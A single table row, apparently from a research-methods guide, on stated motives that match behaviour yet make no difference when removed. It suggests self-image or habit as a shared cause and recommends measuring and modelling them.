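| Answers match behaviour, but removing the stated motive changes nothing | Self-image or habit affects both | Measure self-image and habit, and add them to the model |
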